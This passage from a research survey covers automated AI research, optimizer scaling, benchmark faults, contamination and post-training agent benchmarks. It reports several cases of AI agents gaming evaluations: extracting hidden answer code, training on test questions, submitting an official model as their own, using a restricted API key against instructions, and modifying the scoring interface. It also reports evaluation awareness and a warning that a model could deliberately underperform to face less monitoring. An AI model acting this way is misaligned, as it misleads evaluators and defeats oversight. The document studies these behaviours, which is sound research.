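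*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline. Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The team derived rules for scaling the learning rate with a network's width and depth, instead of tuning the large models from scratch. Under these rules, each update changes a layer's output by a similar amount at every size. The researchers also made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Without this scaling, the speed-up quickly vanished.

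Poor settings can matter so much because loss falls very slowly with compute. According to Qiu and colleagues, a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute, so slightly bad settings at the largest size can erase a real speed-up. Wen and colleagues also extrapolated their settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, but checked them against a full search only for AdamW, where the resulting loss was within 0.003 of the best. Their AdamW baseline is therefore sound, but Muon may have had worse settings, which would make its advantage look smaller than it was. The two experiments also differ in other ways, and neither tests models above 1.4 billion parameters.

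### When to trust a small run

Lourie and colleagues asked whether small experiments can predict the results of larger ones, since many researchers had concluded that models under about 100 million parameters were too unreliable for this. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on models of up to 268 million. The outcome depended mostly on how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the larger models accurately. How they counted parameters hardly mattered, but letting the learning rate decay at the end of each run cut the squared error of the predictions by 98%.

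Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. If an agent tries M random combinations, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks roughly as

M^(−2/γ)

where γ is the effective number of settings, meaning how many independent directions of change affect the loss near its minimum. With γ at 4, doubling M reduces the error by 29%. With γ at 1, it reduces the error by 75%. Lourie and colleagues found that γ falls towards 1 as models grow, so the sensible plan is to search thoroughly on small models and adjust only a little on large ones.

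The method Lourie and colleagues propose depends on three conditions. The training data must stay fixed, so that equal loss means roughly equal capability. Researchers must tune the small models thoroughly. The model must also become less sensitive to its settings as it grows, or the recipe that won at small scale may fail at larger scale. They recommend testing each condition and checking that a scaling law appears at all. If none appears, they suspect the tuning, the model or a bug.

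One study used small models to test whether a transformer should normalize its signals before each processing block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm), a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle. The researchers trained about 1,500 models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs with a billion-parameter model. Pre-norm was easier to tune and reached lower losses across the sizes they tested, which matches the field's conclusion.

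Extrapolation alone would not have settled whether pre-norm or post-norm was better at large scale. The extrapolated curves showed post-norm eventually overtaking pre-norm when each design was fitted with its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they shared one. Estimates of irreducible loss are very unstable at this scale. In another test, Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs, and the estimates varied widely. They therefore relied on the pattern across all their checks, which is reasonable. But they already knew the accepted answer, so the case gives only limited evidence that researchers or agents would interpret the pattern correctly on an open question.

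### How Muon reached large models

Muon is the best example of a speedrun invention that transferred to large models. It first appeared in the contest's third record, and METR rated it a breakthrough because developers later used it for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Developers had to change it along the way. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Liu and colleagues added weight decay and adjusted the update size for each parameter. They then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 used a further variant called MuonClip.

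Muon's advantage over AdamW also holds well beyond 1.4 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, compared Muon, SOAP and AdamW on an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion, using trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. This is evidence against the predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters, but not an exact test, because the prediction was for 20 tokens per parameter and NVIDIA used far more.

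Part of the advantage comes from large batches, which small runs don't use. Large batches let developers spread one training run over more GPUs. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, models trained with Muon and SOAP kept learning efficiently from each token, while models trained with AdamW learned less efficiently. An agent experimenting on eight GPUs has no reason to try batches that size, so it could underrate an optimizer that works well with them.

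Large batches also caused loss spikes with SOAP, because the optimizer's running statistics about past gradients lagged behind the current gradients. Khona and colleagues fixed this by refreshing the calculation at every step and estimating the statistics differently. They also had to write new software, because Muon and SOAP work on whole weight matrices, which standard training software splits among GPUs. An automated research loop that uses only small training runs can find such an optimizer, but it would miss both problems.

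One success is weak evidence of how often speedrun ideas transfer. METR's history contains 77 records, and developers of large models had good reason to notice the one that worked best. METR warns that tricks suited only to small models probably won't carry over.

### Compute as the limit on confirmation

A loop can test candidates on small models as fast as the software allows, but the final check needs large runs. If compute grows with the square of the model's size, the compute used for the two agents' 10,000 speedrun runs in May would be enough for about 150 runs at a billion parameters, or one or two at 10 billion. A lab could test in stages, with models ten times larger at each stage, but if it used the same amount of compute for each, it could advance only one candidate in a hundred to the next stage.

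Faster agents don't change this ratio. They produce more candidates, so the lab can confirm a smaller share of them. According to work that Lourie and colleagues cite, experiments already cost more than the final training run in developing a model.

Developers can save compute by testing many changes together in one larger run, as Karpathy did when his agent's changes, about 20 in all, gave an 11% gain on a bigger model. Such a test measures only the combined effect, so a harmful change can go unnoticed among the helpful ones. Ablation, which removes one change at a time, would find it but would require another large run for each change.

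Forecasts of automated research usually multiply the quality of algorithms by training compute, so better algorithms always help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as there is enough compute to exploit them. Automated research could then greatly improve algorithms, but the benefits would not arrive until developers had built more data centres. The paper also suggests a less restrictive explanation of the history, in which researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were working with ever more compute. If so, agents with a fixed compute budget might find methods better suited to that budget.

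Choosing which candidates to test in a large run still takes judgement, particularly when their small-scale curves are close. The number of confirmed improvements depends mainly on how many large runs a lab can afford, because the runs themselves require no judgement.

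## Why are downstream scores open to dispute?

Developers need downstream scores to learn what a finished model can do, even after a large run has confirmed a drop in loss. More questions and more seeds reduce the random error in a score, but people can still disagree about whether the answer key is right, which attempts should count, or what the score shows about the model.

### Faulty tests and answer keys

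SWE-bench takes its problems from bug reports in 12 public Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and its fix must pass two hidden sets of tests, one for the bug and one for features that already worked. The projects' developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that also works may fail them. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems for such faults, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

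That review missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One problem's tests fail any solution without a function named get_annotation, a name that appears only in the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't include. One description covers a single bug, but the tests check the fixes for three.

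The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which a strong model often failed. That is 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. A model that solved only the others would score about 84%, and scoring higher would require guessing or remembering what the original developers wrote. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher found that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken (27.4%), while a panel of five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, estimates that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That range doesn't count tasks whose tests are so weak that incomplete fixes pass. In OpenAI's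 audit, the engineers saw weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark is broken tasks that these models pass.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed and uses to test models. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final count was higher, at 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

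Checking more of a faulty test's questions will fix it, but running more models on it won't. In mathematics, a careful check usually settles the right answer. In programming, reviewers also have to judge whether a competent engineer could have inferred an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, and they don't always agree. The engineers' judgements of what was wrong with SWE-bench Pro tasks overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

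### Contamination

Contamination means that a model saw test problems or their solutions during training. OpenAI looked for it in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, for 15 turns each. All three could reproduce details of some problems or fixes. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited both the task and the fix, including the line numbers. Contamination also hides faulty tests. One problem requires a parameter that its description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 inferred that it might need the parameter because it recalled the software's release notes.

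Researchers can estimate how much contamination raises a model's score by comparing its results on problems whose solutions the developer has with its results on problems whose solutions the developer lacks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to all 290 problems in the easier tiers, but to the solutions of only 237. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch holds out. In the hardest tier, where Epoch withholds 20 of the 48 problems entirely, the model solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions in the easier tiers, the comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more, so it would probably miss a moderate advantage that a larger held-out set could detect.

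More data would not settle which kinds of prior knowledge are unfair to use. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. A human mathematician might have done the same. Epoch has to decide whether the problem is meant to test if a model can derive the result or if it can find it.

Keeping problems private limits contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports record scores only for private and semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles. But privacy also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. Epoch, for example, has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. Privacy also doesn't help if the test environment contains the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds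 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### The scoring rule

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

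| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

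METR could answer part of this by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again, which would show what Sol can do by permitted means. But it would still have to decide whether finding a loophole is a failure or a skill, and that depends on why someone wants the number. A company buying a programming assistant would call it a failure, but someone studying whether a model could get around security restrictions would count it as a skill.

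A trend can be more reliable than the individual scores behind it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis handles uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every model's horizon rises by the same proportion, the growth rate stays the same. Cheating doesn't raise every horizon by the same proportion, because some models cheat much more than others. The choice of tasks also affects models unequally. When METR changed its task collection for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

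### The harness and the prompt

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

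| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage did this.

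OpenAI objected to the official harness in July because it deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing these two settings raised Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company wants tests to use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the puzzles with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The two sides disagree about whether the benchmark should measure a model under uniform conditions or a product as people use it, so more runs would not resolve the dispute.

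METR believes that the wording of its prompts and task instructions can also affect how often models cheat. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the effect of adding one sentence that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The test used one environment built to tempt models into cheating, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

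Evaluators could try dozens of prompt wordings and measure how much the score varies. They would still have to choose among the average score, the best score and the score for the wording users are most likely to type.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. A benchmark can lack construct validity even if it has a perfect answer key and no contamination. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that lead its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

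Time horizons face the same objection. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too contrived to show whether AI could replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes are costly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks models can handle in real research are much shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks predict.

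METR has tried to narrow this gap. It published its latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker on those that need judgement. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

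Researchers can measure how well a benchmark score predicts performance at work only after someone defines good work. Epoch's employee standard is one organisation's definition. Evaluators can avoid the dispute by giving the score a narrower name, such as "share of bugs fixed in 12 Python projects", which hardly anyone would contest. However, most people who quote SWE-bench want to know about programming in general.

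### Evaluation awareness

Scores from tests of behaviour are also open to dispute because a model may detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, its score does not describe its behaviour in ordinary use.

In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behave in a test and in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether the models respect warnings, and the real cases were similar situations from anonymised logs of OpenAI's Codex. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones. Surprisingly, they respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test.

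The likely reason is that the models often misidentified the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they identified it correctly, but only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions planted in their input, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for one of those instructions. The test cases and real cases matched only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Fable 5.2, by contrast, behaved better when told about the benchmark. Since the effect can go in either direction, evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

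Newer models seem to notice tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states. A judge linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), OpenAI also reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

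These measurements may miss some cases. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test, for instance to face less monitoring afterwards.

How a model behaves in ordinary use is a factual question that more data could in principle settle, but adding cases from a test the model recognises would only repeat the same error. Logs of real use are better evidence about common behaviour, such as ignoring a warning, than about rare, serious misconduct. Realistic tests also need updating because, according to OpenAI's account as reported by Infobae, later models may detect that a setting is artificial when earlier ones did not. A research loop that keeps whatever raises a behaviour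 score could select models that are better at recognising the test.

### Loss involves choices too

People who defend benchmarks can reply that loss also depends on which held-out text is chosen. A different text can reverse a comparison, as it did for models trained on C4 and RedPajama. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares prediction loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not in proportion to it. Many disputes over benchmarks also end in a better test. Epoch AI numbers each version of FrontierMath and lists the changes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one misstated public problem that several models had answered correctly as written.

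Evaluators can make a benchmark score as repeatable as loss by fixing the questions, harness, prompt and scoring rule in advance. But loss has no answer key that could be wrong, because the correct next token is the one in the text. Experts also broadly accept a fixed held-out text for comparing two optimizers on the same training data. They don't broadly agree on how to treat cheating or which harness to use, and correcting the questions won't settle either issue.

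Corrections can also come late. SWE-bench Verified was in wide use for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. Whether a faulty test misleads a research loop in the meantime depends on the fault. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the rankings mostly unchanged, so the faulty version was still a usable guide to which model was better. A test that requires an unstated function name is more dangerous, because an agent can raise the score by training the model on the project's code until it memorizes the name.

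## What have AI agents achieved when the target is a benchmark score after post-training?

A benchmark score after post-training can be almost as clear-cut a target as validation loss if a program marks the answers. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same automated system on a pretraining problem and a post-training problem, so its results show how much the stage of training matters when the target stays clear-cut.

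### The same search on two problems

In this system, a language model proposes an idea in plain English and then writes ten versions of the code change. If a version doesn't fit the existing code, the model gets up to two chances to repair it. The system runs the first version that fits and returns its score.

The pretraining problem is a variant of the NanoGPT speedrun. Each run lasts 25 minutes, and the search uses 1 / validation loss as the score to maximize. The team measures the time to reach the speedrun's target loss only for the winning recipe. During development, some ideas gave the model access to the tokens it was supposed to predict, so the team wrote a scoring function that predicts one token at a time.

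The post-training problem starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model answers each problem several times, a program marks the answers, and training strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage:

advantage = reward for the answer − average reward for the group

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The standard version also divides these values by the spread of rewards in the group. The research target is the model's highest validation accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems, during a run of fixed length. Every problem has a known answer, so nobody has to judge the result.

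The search begins with a batch of 80 ideas for pretraining or 50 for post-training. In the next round, half of the new ideas combine earlier ones that beat the starting recipe, and the other half must differ from earlier ideas. The share of combinations grows in later rounds. The table shows the best results after ten rounds.

| | Pretraining: minutes to target loss | Post-training: accuracy on MATH |
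|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 35.9 | 48.0% |
| Best recipe from the search | 19.7 | 69.4% |
| Best human result | 2.1 | 68.8% |

The human baselines differ too much to conclude that agents have overtaken people at post-training but not at pretraining. The human pretraining record comes from a public contest that had been running for a year and a half, while the post-training result comes from students in one Stanford course who were assigned the same problem as the agents. The agents' lead over the best student is also only 0.6 points, and their score is the highest at any point in the best run among 500 ideas, with no retest on new problems. Luck could easily account for that lead, though not for the 21-point gain over the starting recipe.

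Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the best post-training recipe by removing two of GRPO's safeguards against large updates and then tuning the settings. It found this recipe in the second round and never improved on it. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving its recipes as the search went on.

Si and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas, using the experiment scores as its reward. The average reward rose, but the best idea in each round got no better. In the pretraining problem, the number of ideas that were versions of two simple changes rose from 51 of the first 128 to 119 of 128 by the end. The two changes were swapping one normalization method for another and averaging the weights of several checkpoints.

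The size of the rewards helps explain this collapse. An idea whose code crashed received a reward of 0, while the starting recipe received 1/3.255 = 0.307 and the best recipe from the earlier search would receive 1/3.141 = 0.318. Avoiding a crash therefore raised the reward about 27 times as much as going from the starting recipe to the best one. Ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often, and the model learned to reason less and propose safe changes. The evolutionary search avoids this problem because it builds on the best ideas, however many others fail.

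The same loop worked on both stages of training. But both scores follow a fixed rule, so the experiment can't show how agents would do on a post-training target without one.

### Ten hours with a small base model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gives agents a more open task. In each run, the agent post-trains one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, to score well on one of seven benchmarks. It has ten hours on one H100 GPU and can use the internet, but it gets no starter code or training data. It may use any training method, but may not train on the test questions, change the scoring script or submit a different model.

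The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had post-trained. Opus 4.6 therefore closed 36% of the gap. The average is weighted so that closing a given share of the gap on any benchmark raises it by the same amount.

| Benchmark | Marked by | Base models | Opus 4.6 | Official models | Share of gap closed |
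|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | exact match | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | exact match | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | exact match | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical conversations) | model judge | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | tests | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | exact match | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
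| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | model judge | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

Much of this gain comes from teaching the models to answer in the required format. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so the agent's 25.5% is about what random guessing would give. Base models score below that because they often fail to give a readable answer. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without training them, the average rose from 7.5% to 18.1%.

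How precisely a benchmark can be scored doesn't explain how well agents did on it, since an agent can measure its score exactly and still not find a way to raise it. Agents did worst on creative writing, which a model judge grades, but hardly better on competition maths, where a program can check every answer.

Agents beat the official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and an agent-trained SmolLM3-3B scored 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. BFCL tests whether a model can produce a function call with exactly the right name and values. A base model almost never does, but a few hours of training on examples can teach it the pattern. Google's model is also meant to converse, write code and handle many languages with the same weights, whereas the agent's model only has to call functions. The 28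 pairings produce 28 specialized models, and nobody checked what else each one could still do.

Specialization helps less when the model lacks the underlying ability. Rank and colleagues expect catching up with the official models to require reinforcement learning, training on the outputs of stronger models, or new methods. The agents mostly used supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Only Claude-based agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage.

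### Cheating and how the researchers found it

Some agents raised their scores by training on the test questions. They loaded the test set directly, copied its questions into data they described as synthetic, or used public datasets that contained problems derived from it. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied problems and changed only the function names. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official post-trained model as its own work.

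Two of the benchmarks need a model judge, so the agents received an OpenAI API key to use only for scoring. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. About four hours later, after several failed attempts, it used the key for that purpose anyway. The restriction had probably dropped out of its context window.

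To catch such cases, Rank and colleagues had another agent read the code from every run and look for test data or forbidden models. A flagged run received the base model's score. In the later batch of tests, this auditor raised 23 flags against five agents, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and cheating, since Opus 4.6 also had the highest average score. But the evidence for a general link is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average, 21.6%, and no flags. The auditor can also miss cheating or flag runs that didn't cheat.

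Some of the flagged conduct is close to ordinary engineering. The rules let an agent look at test questions, but Rank and colleagues counted it as contamination when Opus 4.6 studied particular failures and wrote training data to fix them. Engineers routinely read a model's mistakes and collect more examples of the same kind, so deciding what counts as contamination takes judgment.

### Carrying out a plan and changing it

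Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined 1,338 runs from PostTrainBench to find out why agents fall short. They distinguish an agent's strategy from its execution. The strategy consists of the training algorithm, the source of the data and the order of the training stages. Execution covers everything else, such as settings, data formats and bug fixes. If an agent never changes its first strategy, its shortfall has two parts:

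total gap = (best possible score − best score with the first strategy) + (best score with the first strategy − score reached)

Better execution can close only the second part. Lim and colleagues argue that agents execute reliably and that the first part is the main constraint. They could identify the strategy in 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments, and the agent changed strategy in only 74 of them (2.1%). The initial strategy also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all of a model's weights, while Codex usually trained a small set of added weights.

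The team then tested what might get an agent to change its approach, with Opus 4.6 training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks. They first gave the agent a journal of past experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed each checkpoint. With this help, it closed 75% of the gap to the official model, up from 49%. In the one run per benchmark that the team examined closely, the agent adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, it wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it, and trained 14 supervised variants instead.

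Spending more tokens on reasoning didn't change the strategy either. A human review before training did change the first strategy, but the agent then stuck to the new one just as firmly. An instruction partway through the run to switch from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning did work. Starting from the same checkpoint with the same time left, the redirected run reached 65.2% on GSM8K, compared with 47.8% when the agent continued on its own. It also scored 62.8% on HumanEval, compared with 52.0%, and solved two of 30 AIME problems, compared with none. The agent kept supervised fine-tuning every time the instruction asked it to reconsider without naming an alternative.

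This is good evidence that better strategies were available to the agents, but weaker evidence that strategy is the main constraint. The researchers tested only one randomly selected run per benchmark, and they chose when to intervene and which new strategy to use after seeing how that run had gone. Help with execution raised the average score by 15 points, compared with about 12 for the three switches. Switching also doesn't always help. In the 16 runs in which agents changed their training algorithm unprompted, 15 of the 35 switches went back to supervised fine-tuning, and at least one new method made the model worse.

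Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 gave erratic results or contaminated their training data in preliminary runs. In some runs, Fable 5 modified the official scoring interface, so cheating has persisted in better models.

### Better tools for the same benchmark

Two later systems each address one side of this distinction. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on execution. It gives an agent fixed procedures for preparing data, training, scoring and keeping records, based on the habits of human engineers. On PostTrainBench, it raised GPT-5.4's average score from 23.2% to 26.9% and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, from 12.1% to 19.6%.

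The smaller gain is hard to distinguish from differences between experiments. GPT-5.4 in Codex without the added tools scored 19.0%, 20.2% and 23.2% in three papers, and that spread is as wide as the gain. The larger gain is more convincing. The changes that helped most often were choosing training data similar to the benchmark and correcting the chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a standard way to teach models human preferences, helped in only one of 35 attempts.

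*TrainExplorer* (2026) focuses on strategy. A planning agent consults a library of more than 300 papers and lists possible methods. Other agents then change one component at a time to identify what caused each gain or loss. With the open model GLM-5.2, the system averaged 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Code with the same model and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It changed strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. In a test on one base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by 3.6. These results support the view that fixed strategies hold agents back, although careful execution also mattered.

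TrainExplorer closes 72% of the gap to the official models, twice the share that the best agent closed in March. It beats the official models by 7 points on function calls but scores 34.7% against their 70.2% on creative writing.

None of these scores comes from a strictly held-out test. PostTrainBench forbids training on the test questions, but an agent may run the official scoring script on the benchmark that decides its final result as often as time allows. Yu and colleagues have the agent read 15 scored test questions and their correct answers after each experiment, although a filter is supposed to keep test questions out of the training data. *TrainExplorer* returns whichever candidate scored highest under the evaluator that guided the search. A high score may therefore partly reflect luck or a close fit to those particular questions.

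### One general model and a sealed test

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set stricter rules and a harder task. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a single model that does well on six kinds of task: maths, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step action in a simulated household. The agents could see their scores on a development suite with one test of each kind. A second suite, which the agents didn't know existed, tested the same abilities with different questions. The rule for choosing the final model was fixed in advance and used only the development scores. Fixed rules or programs marked every answer, and the agents had no access to the marking.

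The agents worked for 104 hours, each with eight GPUs, at a total cost of about $11,800.

| Model | Development suite | Sealed suite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (official) | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 (official) | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model and the official Instruct model are statistically indistinguishable on both suites. If the agents had only fitted the development questions, their model should have done clearly worse on the sealed ones. This is the strongest evidence so far that agents can do general post-training as well as train specialized models.

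On the sealed suite, the agents' model scored lower than the Instruct model on logic (62.5 against 77.7) and maths (33.3 against 42.5), but made up the difference on the other four tasks, where it led by 4 to 8 points. Its largest lead was on multi-step action, for which the agents had trained it on recorded solutions from the same simulated household that the task uses. Without that task, its average would be about a point below the Instruct model's. The official Thinking model, which reasons at length before answering, scored well above both. The agents could not call a stronger model, but most of their first training data came from a public collection of reasoning written by stronger models.

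Unlike the agents that Lim and colleagues studied, these agents used several training methods in turn. They fine-tuned on examples, used reinforcement learning, averaged one another's models, and then trained on the combined model's best answers. They had a newer model, ten times as much time, and starter code for the first three methods, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference. All four agents still chose the same main data source within an hour, and they never compared two sources with everything else held equal. As on the speedrun, they mostly recombined known methods.

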